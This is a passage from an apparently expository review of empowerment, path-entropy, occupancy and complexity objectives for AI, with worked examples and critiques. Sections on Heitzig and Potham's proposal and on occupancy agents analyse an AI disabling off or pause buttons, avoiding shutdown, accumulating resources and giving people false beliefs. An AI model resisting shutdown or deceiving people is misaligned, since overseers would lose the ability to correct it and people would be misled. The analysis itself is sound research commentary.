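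*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) estimates a person's empowerment with a neural network trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later. The paper also relates this measure to reward and, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, if rewards are spread uniformly over all states, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward an agent can expect. People's wishes aren't spread uniformly, since most ways of arranging the furniture in a room, for example, are of no use to anybody.

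When effective empowerment is calculated from actual behavior instead of the maximum, a person who could do anything but always does the same thing scores zero, because their actions carry no information. An assistant could raise the score by making the person less predictable.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write programs. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, and the programmer has to find the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that stops when it reaches a real decision.

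To train it, they cut a finished program at a random point and asked a language model how probable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop. The link to empowerment is an inequality:

influence of the next word on the future ≤ entropy of the next word.

When the programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it gives them hardly any influence, so the assistant may as well do it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give them much influence. For example, the choice between two variable names can be unpredictable and still make no difference to what the program does. The method therefore identifies text that the assistant can safely write, but the points where it hands control back to the programmer aren't necessarily important.

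The language model Gemma 3 wrote the training text, which was attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Gemma then played the human programmer on 554 test problems. With one small assistant model, the new method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Since Gemma also wrote the training text, the assistant may partly have learned to predict Gemma. Ellis and colleagues also tried a different model, Llama 3.3, as the programmer, and their method again performed best.

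A double-blind study with 18 people then compared the new assistant with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Each participant worked with each assistant for 15 minutes. Fourteen of the 18 (78 percent) said they would enjoy the new assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

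The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. In the simulation, the assistant wrote only text with a probability of at least about 80 percent, but for the study Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at about 6 percent after a pilot. The results therefore support a useful way of training a coding assistant, but provide little evidence about an AI whose final goal is human empowerment.

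User preference is a doubtful test of whether an assistant empowers people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This is a good reason to look for a training signal other than user satisfaction, and a reason not to rely on the 14 people who preferred the new assistant.

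### When helping one person costs another

Each of these assistants had one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The user and the bystander walked to goals on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. The assistant could move the boxes. In some runs it received a reward for the user's empowerment, and in others for helping the user reach a goal it inferred.

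Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
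| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Neither objective included harming the bystander.

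An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment did less damage than one that pursued the user's goal, and the difference was largest when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because their program estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random. The assistant had therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements and had less to gain from stopping them. If so, the 27 percent figure is low partly because of a shortcut in the calculation. The baseline also matters, because an assistant that acts at random sometimes freezes the bystander too.

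Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. Suppose that, compared with a random assistant, the assistant makes 20 more moves that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit each. If everything else it does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 8 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and it can't predict how often assistants will make such moves. The percentages in the table can't predict this either, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to place boxes where they would trap the user.

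One remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 other layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 percent of those 106, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. However, the user reached fewer goals. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts, a decision that the formula for a single user doesn't require.

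### Adding up the power of many people

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have worked out the most detailed answer to that question. In a 2025 paper, they reported a small experiment in which a robot shared a grid with a person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and it was rewarded only for the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

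That paper chose many of its formulas because they would give the robot good incentives. For example, it had the simulated person expect the worst action that the robot hadn't ruled out. This was to give the robot a reason to make promises, not to describe how people think. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead derives most of its formulas from axioms. It starts from the goals a person might have and reaches the AI's choice of action in five steps.

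In the first step, a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. The person's capability C for that goal is 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise

C = γₕ × expected value of C one step later,

where γₕ is slightly less than 1. C is therefore the chance of reaching the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.90. The calculation uses a model of how the person would behave if they had this goal, including their mistakes.

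The second step combines all of a person's possible goals into their individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has four goals with a capability of 1/2 each. The squares add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits. Channel capacity would give both people 1 bit, because it doesn't count reliability in this way.

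This step has a weakness, because C counts a goal as attainable even if the person has no control over whether it happens. For example, a passenger locked in a train at the first of eight stations is certain to reach all eight. If being at each station is a separate goal, the formula gives the passenger 2.9 bits of power with γₕ = 0.99. Choosing goals so that every course of events fulfills exactly one, as suggested in the 2025 paper, would prevent this, but the 2026 axioms only require the goals to cover every state.

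The third step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P is negative however much power the other gains. A person's last choice between two options is therefore protected, but with ξ = 1 only against the gains of one other person who also has 1 bit. To protect it against 8 billion such people, ξ would have to be about 33. Someone with one bit less than their neighbor would then count about 8.6 billion times as heavily, and the AI would work almost entirely for the least powerful person it could do anything for. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

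The fourth step adds up the AI's penalties over time, with later penalties counting for less. The penalty at each moment is 2^(−ηP), which rises steeply as people's power, P, falls. With η = 1, a future with P = 1 and then P = 3 has a total penalty of 0.625 before discounting, while one with P = 2 throughout has 0.5. The AI therefore prefers steady power to a shortage followed by a surplus. Another parameter, ρ, determines how strongly it avoids uncertain futures.

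In the last step, the AI chooses its actions by soft maximization, so it usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring one. The parameter βᵣ determines how often. With βᵣ = 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice them.

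### What the proofs settle

The proofs show that certain axioms lead to certain formulas, which doesn't make the axioms right. They also leave a good deal for the designer to supply:

| Ingredient | What it determines | Basis in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Which states exist and what each action leads to | Assumption |
| List of humans | Whose power counts | Assumption |
| Possible goals | What counts as an option | Axiom that they cover every state; otherwise open |
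| Model of human behavior | How well people would pursue each goal, given their habits, norms and mistakes | Assumption |
| γₕ | How much a delay reduces a capability | Choice of the simplest formula |
| ζ | How much reliable options count | Proof from the axioms that it exceeds 1; argument for 2 |
| ξ | How much the least powerful count | Proof from the axioms that it is positive; value open |
| γᵣ | How much the distant future counts | Proof from the axioms that it lies between 0 and 1; value open |
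| η | How much the AI evens out power over time | Choice of a positive value |
| ρ | How much the AI avoids uncertainty | Choice of a positive value |
| βᵣ | How closely the AI follows the score | Choice of a common formula; value open |
| Order of the sums | Whether to combine people or moments first | Practical choice |

Heitzig and Potham also suggest optional safeguards, such as making the AI assume that it may break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them depend on it.

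Four further results describe what the AI would do in very simple situations. In one, a person might press the wrong button. With an error rate of 10 percent and γₕ = 0.99, the AI asks for confirmation once before it obeys, which raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would reduce capability through delay more than it would increase it by preventing errors. In another, the AI makes binding promises about its behavior, because a person can plan better if they know how it will react. This result assumes a perfectly rational person.

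The result about switching the AI off is less reassuring. In most cases the AI disables a button that would destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless people press it too often or depend on the AI too much. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where the AI adds 10 bits to a person's power, it disables the pause button if the chance that the person presses it exceeds about 1 in 11 per step.

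That limit appears to be much too generous. The proof uses y^(−ξη) as the penalty when a person has y bits, but the paper's own definitions make it 2^(−ξηy). Under those definitions, with ξ and η both equal to 1, the AI disables the pause button once the chance exceeds about 1 in 1,000. An AI that added only 2 bits would tolerate a chance of 1 in 3, so the more useful the AI is, the less it tolerates interruptions.

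The paper also argues, without formal analysis, that its AI would usually follow social norms and divide resources equally between people, and that it might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

### Enjoyment, mistakes and harm

An AI that always aims to give people more options might never want them to use any up. It would prefer that a retired couple keep their savings rather than spend them on a trip. A good reply to the simplest version of this objection is that a trip the AI would never let the couple take isn't an option, so blocking it lowers their power. Heitzig and Potham's AI eventually carries out a command for the same reason.

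The reply covers what people ask for, but a powerful AI would also do much that nobody had specifically asked for. If it had to choose between building a workshop and a concert hall, it would build whichever let people reach more goals, and an evening of music would count as one goal among billions. Cannell would have the AI learn what people enjoy. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar extension in which the AI gradually gives more weight to the goals people actually seem to have. Either change would probably help, but the AI would then need the model of people's wishes that the proposal was meant to avoid.

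Another objection is that people with more options make more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham reply that their AI takes this into account, and they prove that it limits how many options it offers, but the limit is high. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. If the designer sets the parameter ζ to 2, the AI would offer them 19 options, and they would pick the right one only 53 percent of the time. With two options they would be right 95 percent of the time, but the formula gives them 0.9 bits of power instead of 2.4. With ζ = 10, the AI would offer only two options, so how often people go wrong depends heavily on the designer's choice of ζ.

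People can also use their power against each other. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to provide dangerous tools only if it thinks people probably won't hurt themselves, and to be stricter about tools for hurting others, because the victim's loss of power would count heavily. This reasoning is plausible for murder or theft, which take away most of what a victim could do. It works less well for an hour of pain that leaves the victim's options unchanged, because the formula doesn't count pain itself.

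### Who counts, and pressure to change people

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach has to settle who counts as human, and reply that other approaches face the same problem. That is true, but their formula makes the problem unusually serious because every person adds a term to the sum, and a larger sum lowers P. With ξ = 1, P is 10 for one person with 10 bits, 9 for two such people, and about 8.4 for three.

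If the sum covered only the living, the AI could raise its score by letting the population shrink. The designer can prevent this by keeping the dead in the sum as people with almost no power, so that each death would lower the score a lot. But then the designer has to say when a future child enters the sum, and whether it is better for that child never to exist. Averaging over people wouldn't solve the problem either, because the average rises when the least powerful disappear.

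The AI could also raise its score by changing people. Heitzig and Potham note that if people think more clearly in some situations than in others, the AI has a reason to create the situations where they think clearly. That could mean better schools and more sleep, or a drug that makes people pursue any goal without hesitation. Someone who refuses to lie reaches fewer of their possible goals than someone who lies whenever it helps, so the AI might prefer people who are willing to lie.

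Liars reduce the power of those they deceive, so the AI has a reason to preserve scruples that protect other people. It has no such reason to preserve a private vow or a religious rule that limits only the person who follows it. Heitzig and Potham concede that the AI itself might give people false beliefs about each other if true ones would lead them to cooperate less well. They propose a penalty for such false beliefs, but also say it isn't clear that these effects are bad, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defense assumes that the formula measures everything that matters about power, but they chose soft maximization because they doubt that it does.

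## Causal entropic forces: rewarding the number of open futures

Empowerment counts only the futures an agent can choose between. In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a force that pushes a system toward states with more possible futures, including those that come about by chance.

### A force toward more possible paths

The idea comes from physics. A stretched rubber band contracts largely because its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones, so random motion tends to tangle them. Physicists describe this pull as a temperature multiplied by the rate at which entropy changes from one state to the next. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept that form but measured the entropy of whole paths into the future instead of arrangements at a single moment. They call this quantity causal path entropy:

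S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X) d(path).

X is the system's present state, and τ is the horizon, the fixed length of time each path lasts. Pr(path | X) is the probability that the system follows a particular path from X, averaged over everything its surroundings might do. The integral sums over all paths. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts the result into physical units. Without k, and with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives a result in bits.

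The force is

F = T_c ∇S(X, τ).

The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which a small change in the present state would raise the entropy fastest, and how steep the rise would be. T_c, the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. The designer picks its value, so it is not a physical temperature that could be measured.

The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if every position offers the same futures, or if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random. In a deterministic world, only one path follows from each state, so the entropy is zero. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore added small random kicks to the parts that the force acts on, much as air molecules jostle a speck of dust.

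A program can use these kicks to estimate the force by sampling. It simulates many random futures from the present state and records the first kick, f, and the improbability of the whole path, −ln Pr, for each one. It then averages f × (−ln Pr) and multiplies the result by 2T_c/T_r, where T_r is the temperature of the source of the kicks. Suppose half the futures begin with a kick of one unit to the right and half with an equal kick to the left. If −ln Pr averages 12 after a kick to the right and 10 after a kick to the left, the average product is (12 − 10)/2 = 1, so the force points right. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could do this with a learned model of its world.

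### Four demonstrations

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four simple mechanical systems. None of them had a programmed task, but each needed a number of choices.

| Simulation | Set-up | What happened | Choices that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a box | A particle in a two-dimensional box, with the force acting in both directions | It moved to the center | The walls, without which every position would be equally good |
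| Cart and pole | A pole hanging from a cart, with the force acting only on the cart | The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright | A force strong enough to lift the pole, and a horizon longer than half a swing |
| Tool use | A large disc, a small loose disc, and another small disc in a tube too narrow for the large one | The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, which freed the disc inside | The sizes of the discs and the tube, and which disc the force moved |
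| Cooperation | Two discs in separate compartments, each with a handle on a string that could bring down a third disc | They lined up and pushed both handles down together, which brought the third disc within reach | Masses and drag that made joint pulling much stronger, and uneven starting positions that made timing matter |

In the cooperation puzzle, each disc had its own force, and no rule required them to cooperate. They cooperated because the entropy covers every moving part of the system, including parts that the force does not act on. A disc adds many more possible paths when others can knock it about than when it is stuck out of reach. If the designer had left the third disc out of the model, the forces on the other two would not have driven them to retrieve it.

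The formula has only two free parameters, T_c, which sets the strength of the force, and τ, the time horizon, but both have to suit the system. Interesting behavior appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own motion and the horizon was long compared with the time that motion took.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that anyone could run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then label them as a hand, a tool and food. This is a little unfair, since Wissner-Gross and Freer based the puzzles on real experiments with chimpanzees, crows and elephants. But in each puzzle the solution also opened more futures, so the same force would probably fail at a puzzle that required one disc to trap another in the tube.

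### What the paper claimed and what its author claimed elsewhere

The paper suggests that causal entropic forces "might" serve as a general model of adaptive behavior. Wissner-Gross made a much stronger claim in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He also said that Entropica, the software behind the demonstrations, needed no explicit goal and determined its own objective. That is misleading, because the formula is Entropica's objective, and people choose the horizon, the strength of the force and the contents of the model.

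The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the work in The New Yorker on 6 May 2013, in "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything" (title as listed in Davis, *Writings for a general audience*). In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) reports that they called the physics "made up" because real particles don't behave this way. He replies that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented rule. Ball had at first protested against their criticism, but partly changed his mind after watching a promotional video for Entropica.

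This objection matters for a theory of nature but not for a proposed goal, because engineers can program a machine to pursue a quantity even if no particle follows it. More relevantly, Davis told Ball that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, but AI researchers want explanatory or computing power and care little about brevity.

Ball found the paper sober but the video over the top. The video claimed that Entropica could earn money by trading stocks without being told to, and Ball asked whether it had really made money or had only done fairly well in a simple simulation. He concluded that until Entropica solved real problems, the work remained an interesting piece of exploratory physics.

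### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula cannot explain even the simple demonstrations. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, each kick adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. For example, someone on an open line who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right has 1,024 equally likely ten-step paths from any starting point, so the path entropy is 10 bits everywhere. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is the force.

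Perfectly reflecting walls don't change this, because a bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image. If the walls absorbed the particle instead, the entropy could vary with position, but then the behavior would come entirely from the walls. Kappen allows that hidden parts of the system might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle in a box or the balanced pole. Shrinking the time steps to zero doesn't help either, because the entropy becomes infinite. The entropy can be measured relative to some standard motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

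Kappen could be right and the simulations could still have run as reported, if a different quantity produced the behavior. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as giving every available path the same probability. The entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, which does depend on position. In a corridor of five cells, a walker who must step left or right each time has four two-step paths from the middle cell but only two from an end cell, so the entropy is 2 bits in the middle and 1 bit at the end. This version pushes the walker away from the walls. But continuous space contains infinitely many paths, so someone has to choose which paths count as different.

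### Two rooms that separate path entropy from empowerment

An empowerment researcher in the LessWrong thread called the idea "essentially identical" to empowerment. The two are close in the 2013 demonstrations because the random kicks acted only on the parts that the force could move, so the kicks represented actions that the system might take. The two objectives diverge when the world contains randomness that nobody controls.

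Suppose one room has a single button, which leads to one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The path entropy there is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, but empowerment is zero because an agent with only one action cannot influence the outcome. Another room has eight buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different outcome. An agent that presses them equally often has a path entropy of 3 bits, and its empowerment is also 3 bits. An agent that maximizes path entropy therefore prefers the room with one button, while one that maximizes empowerment prefers the room with eight.

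The room with one button is like a lottery, and the other is like a well-stocked shop. People who say they want to keep their options open usually mean that they want to be able to choose, as in the shop, so empowerment is closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

### Using futures instead of keeping them open

Like an empowerment maximizer, an agent that only wants open futures has no reason to use them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed rewarding an agent for actually doing varied things and reaching varied states. Their maximum occupancy principle gives the agent the goal of maximizing the expected value of

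Σ γᵗ [α H(action) + β H(next state)],

where the sum runs over future steps t. H(action) is the entropy of the agent's own choice in its current state, and H(next state) is the uncertainty that remains about the result once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and γ discounts later steps.

In the two-room example, the single random button earns 10β per press and the eight reliable buttons earn 3α. With α = 1, the agent prefers the random button if β is above 0.3 and the eight buttons if β is below 0.3. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β, which penalizes unpredictable results, would make the objective resemble empowerment.

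They also prove that this kind of entropy is the only measure of path occupancy that meets three conditions: rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancy of its parts. The proof justifies using entropy, but it doesn't determine α, β or γ.

In the simulations, agents usually had limited energy or could die in other ways. A dead agent has only one possible action forever, so it receives no further reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the new agent with one rewarded for food or survival, and made the second agent act randomly often enough that the two lived about equally long.

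In an arena with four rooms and a food source in each, the occupancy agent visited all the rooms, while the food seeker mostly stayed near one source. When its energy was low, the occupancy agent went straight to food. An occupancy-maximizing mouse lured a cat around an obstacle and then went for the food. This mouse ran clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for survival made up to 90 percent of its circuits clockwise. With a pole mounted on a cart, the occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, while the agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright.

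With β above zero, the agent could also get stuck in a room where its moves had random results. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from that room. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* similarly attributes the agents' apparently purposeful behavior to this weight on later steps. But hunger makes an agent leave such a room only if the food is elsewhere.

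Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe an agent's behavior in another experiment as a basic form of altruism. The agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, and with β = 1 almost all the time. The agent gave the pet more space because that made the pet's position harder to predict. It would have had the same reason to release a pet that was running around in terror, so "altruism" overstates what the experiment shows.

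The follow-up *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* tests agents that cannot always see whether food is available. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed a food source in each of two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid, and an agent could check a source only by going there. They compared an occupancy agent with an active inference agent, which seeks states it prefers and tries to reduce its uncertainty. When the two had similarly random policies and comparable lifespans, the occupancy agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. More cautious active inference agents lived longer but mostly stayed near one source.

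An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead, and the sources were eight steps apart. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about empowerment with a longer horizon. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero, so they didn't test what the agent would do if it valued randomness in the world.

Wide-ranging behavior doesn't guarantee that an agent learns much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a five-state world in which only one starting action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. With α = β = 1 and a policy that depends only on the current state, the best occupancy agent learns the fact only one time in three. In another example, an agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or keep a display whose digit it can change. An empowerment maximizer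 always keeps the display, because control over the digit is worth 1 bit whenever the display is active.

### What a powerful agent would seek

A powerful agent with either goal would try to keep operating. How strongly an occupancy agent avoids being switched off depends on its discount factor, γ. Suppose such an agent, with α = 1 and β = 0, normally has nine safe actions at each step. With γ = 0.99, its future is worth about 317 bits, and being switched off is worth nothing. If one of the nine actions would switch it off for good, its best policy is about 10⁹⁴ times less likely to choose that action than any of the others. With γ = 0.5, its future is worth only about 6 bits, and it switches itself off about one time in 73 when faced with the same choice.

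The horizon also determines whether the agent accumulates resources. Suppose it can have 10 bits of variety per step from the start, or have none for 1,000 steps while it builds machines and then 20 bits per step. An agent that adds up entropy over a fixed horizon builds the machines only if it looks more than 2,000 steps ahead. An occupancy agent builds them only if γ is above about 0.9993. An agent with a long enough horizon would keep expanding as long as it expected each expansion to produce enough variety later.

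How it would use those resources depends on the coarse-graining, the choice of which differences count. If every microscopic difference counts, an agent that maximizes path entropy has little reason to care about people. A million people who each make one unpredictable choice among eight every second produce 3 million bits per second. A random number generator that produces a billion bits per second contributes more than 300 times as much to the objective, and it is much easier to copy than a million people.

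Rewarding only the agent's own choices removes the incentive to seek out the generator but creates another unintended maximum. Suppose a keyboard has a million keys that aren't connected to anything. If each key counts as a separate action, typing at random yields almost 20 bits per step, compared with about 3 bits for choosing at random among nine useful actions. The agent would score well by shutting itself in a safe bunker and typing. A designer can prevent this by merging actions that have the same effect, but then has to decide which effects count as the same.

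The designer could also count only differences in what people do. The agent would then have a reason to keep people alive and give them room to move, but it could also raise its score by making them less predictable, as could an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment. Suppose someone goes to the same workplace on 99 mornings out of 100 and otherwise picks one of seven other places at random. Their destination adds about 0.1 bits per morning. If they rolled an eight-sided die every morning to choose among the eight places, it would add 3 bits. The agent would therefore have a reason to undermine steady jobs, regular habits and promise-keeping, which make people's futures easier to predict.

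## Complexity as the thing to be maximized

Most people would rather the universe contained forests, cities and scientific theories than dust. Neither unpredictability nor energy explains this preference. Every grain in a dust cloud can move at random, so dust can be unpredictable too. As Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe*, a vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy (the energy available to do work) than a human body, but is less complex. Vidal and Delahaye add that making an aluminum ingot, a very simple object, takes a lot of energy.

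A forest seems to have more structure than dust, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure structure. Most of these measures apply to strings of zeros and ones, so someone first has to describe the forest as a string.

### Counting only the regular part

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is highest for random noise. No program can compute it exactly, but compressing the string gives an upper limit. Bennett explains that organized things such as genomes score lower than noise because most sequences would not produce a working organism. The complexity a genome does have comes largely from "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way.

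The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd therefore proposed effective complexity, which counts only an object's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, gave it a precise definition. Imagine a scientist who has a string x and looks for a random process E that might have produced it. Describing the process takes K(E) bits, and its entropy H(E) measures how much it leaves to chance. E is a good explanation if x is a typical result of it and if

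K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ,

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x and Δ is a small allowance. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good explanations. For a million coin tosses, a good explanation is "toss a coin a million times". This process has a million bits of entropy but takes only about 20 bits to describe, plus a small overhead, so noise scores almost nothing.

Sophistication is nearly the same idea, but uses a set of strings instead of a random process. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that lists a set in which x is a typical member, provided that the set can be used to describe x almost as briefly as possible.

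Some strings score close to their full length on both measures, but they are peculiar. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), strings of nearly maximal sophistication encode which smaller programs eventually stop, which no program can determine in general. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) add in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that the only known way to produce such a string is a somewhat exotic mathematical construction.

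A forest would probably score very low on sophistication, as noise does, even though the measure is meant to separate the two. If simple physical laws, a simple starting state and chance produced the forest, then "whatever these laws typically produce after 13.8 billion years" is a short description of a set that contains it as a typical member, and everything particular to the forest counts as chance. Aaronson and colleagues use this argument to show that a short program with random choices almost always produces something of low sophistication.

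A limit on computing time would block this argument, since nobody could compute a forest from the laws of physics, but someone has to choose the limit. Sophistication is also harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity, because it requires searching for the best set and the best way to pick x out of it at the same time.

### Counting the work

Logical depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from a short description. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary. He treats the extra bits as ad hoc assumptions. A program that contains a million digits of π is fast, but nearly all of its million bits are unnecessary.

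Depth is different from age. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have produced it, while an equally old rock may be shallow because its history was so uneventful that a computer could simulate it quickly. Bennett also proves that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the slow growth law. This result appeals to Vidal and Delahaye, who think an object is more valuable the harder it would be to rebuild.

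With enough effort, one can prove that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow, because proving shallowness would require proving that some fast program can't be shortened. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, the time a computer takes to unpack a compressed file. It misses a lot because ordinary compression programs can't find patterns like the one in the digits of π.

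The number of steps also depends on the computer. Bennett notes that one machine may need about t² steps for what another does in t. The choice of machine can therefore change what an agent that maximizes expected depth will choose. Suppose it can have an object that is a million steps deep on the faster machine, or an even chance of getting either one that is 1.5 million steps deep or nothing. The gamble has an expected depth of 750,000 steps, so the agent takes the certain object. If the slower machine needs the square of each number of steps, the certain object is 1 trillion steps deep and the gamble's expected depth is 1.125 trillion, so the agent takes the gamble.

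Aaronson and colleagues also object that short, fast programs can produce intricate patterns, which would be shallow however rich they looked. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, such patterns come from a few rules that switch cells on a grid on and off.

### Four strings of a million bits

The table compares the measures on four strings. Exact values depend on the choice of computer. "Estimate" marks entries that nobody has proved or measured.

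| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 20 bits for the length, plus a short program | About the same | Minimal: the time needed to print the string |
| Coin tosses | About 1,000,000 bits | About 20 bits, plus a small overhead | Minimal |
| Binary digits of π | Perhaps 1,000 bits (estimate) | No more than that (estimate) | Probably higher than for zeros or coin tosses (estimate) |
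| Genome, 500,000 DNA letters | Several hundred thousand bits (estimate) | Low in theory, but perhaps thousands of bits or more with a limit on computing time (estimate) | Very high (estimate) |

The first entry follows Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, according to which a million identical bits are about as complex as the number 1,000,000. The estimate of the genome's Kolmogorov complexity is based on the assumption that DNA compresses only modestly. Bennett more cautiously attributes at least several percent of a genome's capacity to frozen accidents, which would be tens of thousands of bits for this genome.

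Vidal and Delahaye give the digits of π as an example of a deep string, but Bennett says only that they may be deep. A laptop can compute a million digits of π in about a second, and *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* states that efficiently computable strings are not deep under Bennett's definition.

Coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity and tie with the zeros for the lowest logical depth. Effective complexity, without a time limit, barely separates the four strings. Only logical depth clearly ranks the genome first, as most people would, but the genome's depth is also one of the hardest entries to check. That value depends on the assumption that no short program could produce the same sequence much faster than evolution did.

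### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to explain why complexity seems to rise and then fall while entropy only rises. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup first contains two layers, which are easy to describe. Fully mixed coffee is easy to describe too. In between, the cream forms tendrils, which take much longer to describe.

Aaronson and colleagues' model is a square grid that starts with cream in every cell of the top half and coffee in every cell of the bottom half. At each step, one cream particle and a neighboring coffee particle trade places. To estimate entropy, they saved the grid as a file, compressed it and measured its size. To estimate complexity, they blurred the grid by averaging nearby cells, then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They call the compressed size of the result apparent complexity. In their simulations, entropy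 rose until it leveled off, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell.

Aaronson and colleagues found the same pattern in another version, in which each cream particle wandered independently and any number could share a cell, but there it was an artifact of the blurring. Where the average lay close to the border between two categories, tiny fluctuations flipped cells from one to the other and made the picture look complicated. When they used seven categories and smoothed out small differences within each row, the peak remained in the first version and mostly disappeared in the second.

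Theory supports the correction. If the particles move independently and the blur is coarse enough, one can calculate the whole blurred picture from the grid's width n and the time t, so its complexity is at most

log₂ n + log₂ t + a constant.

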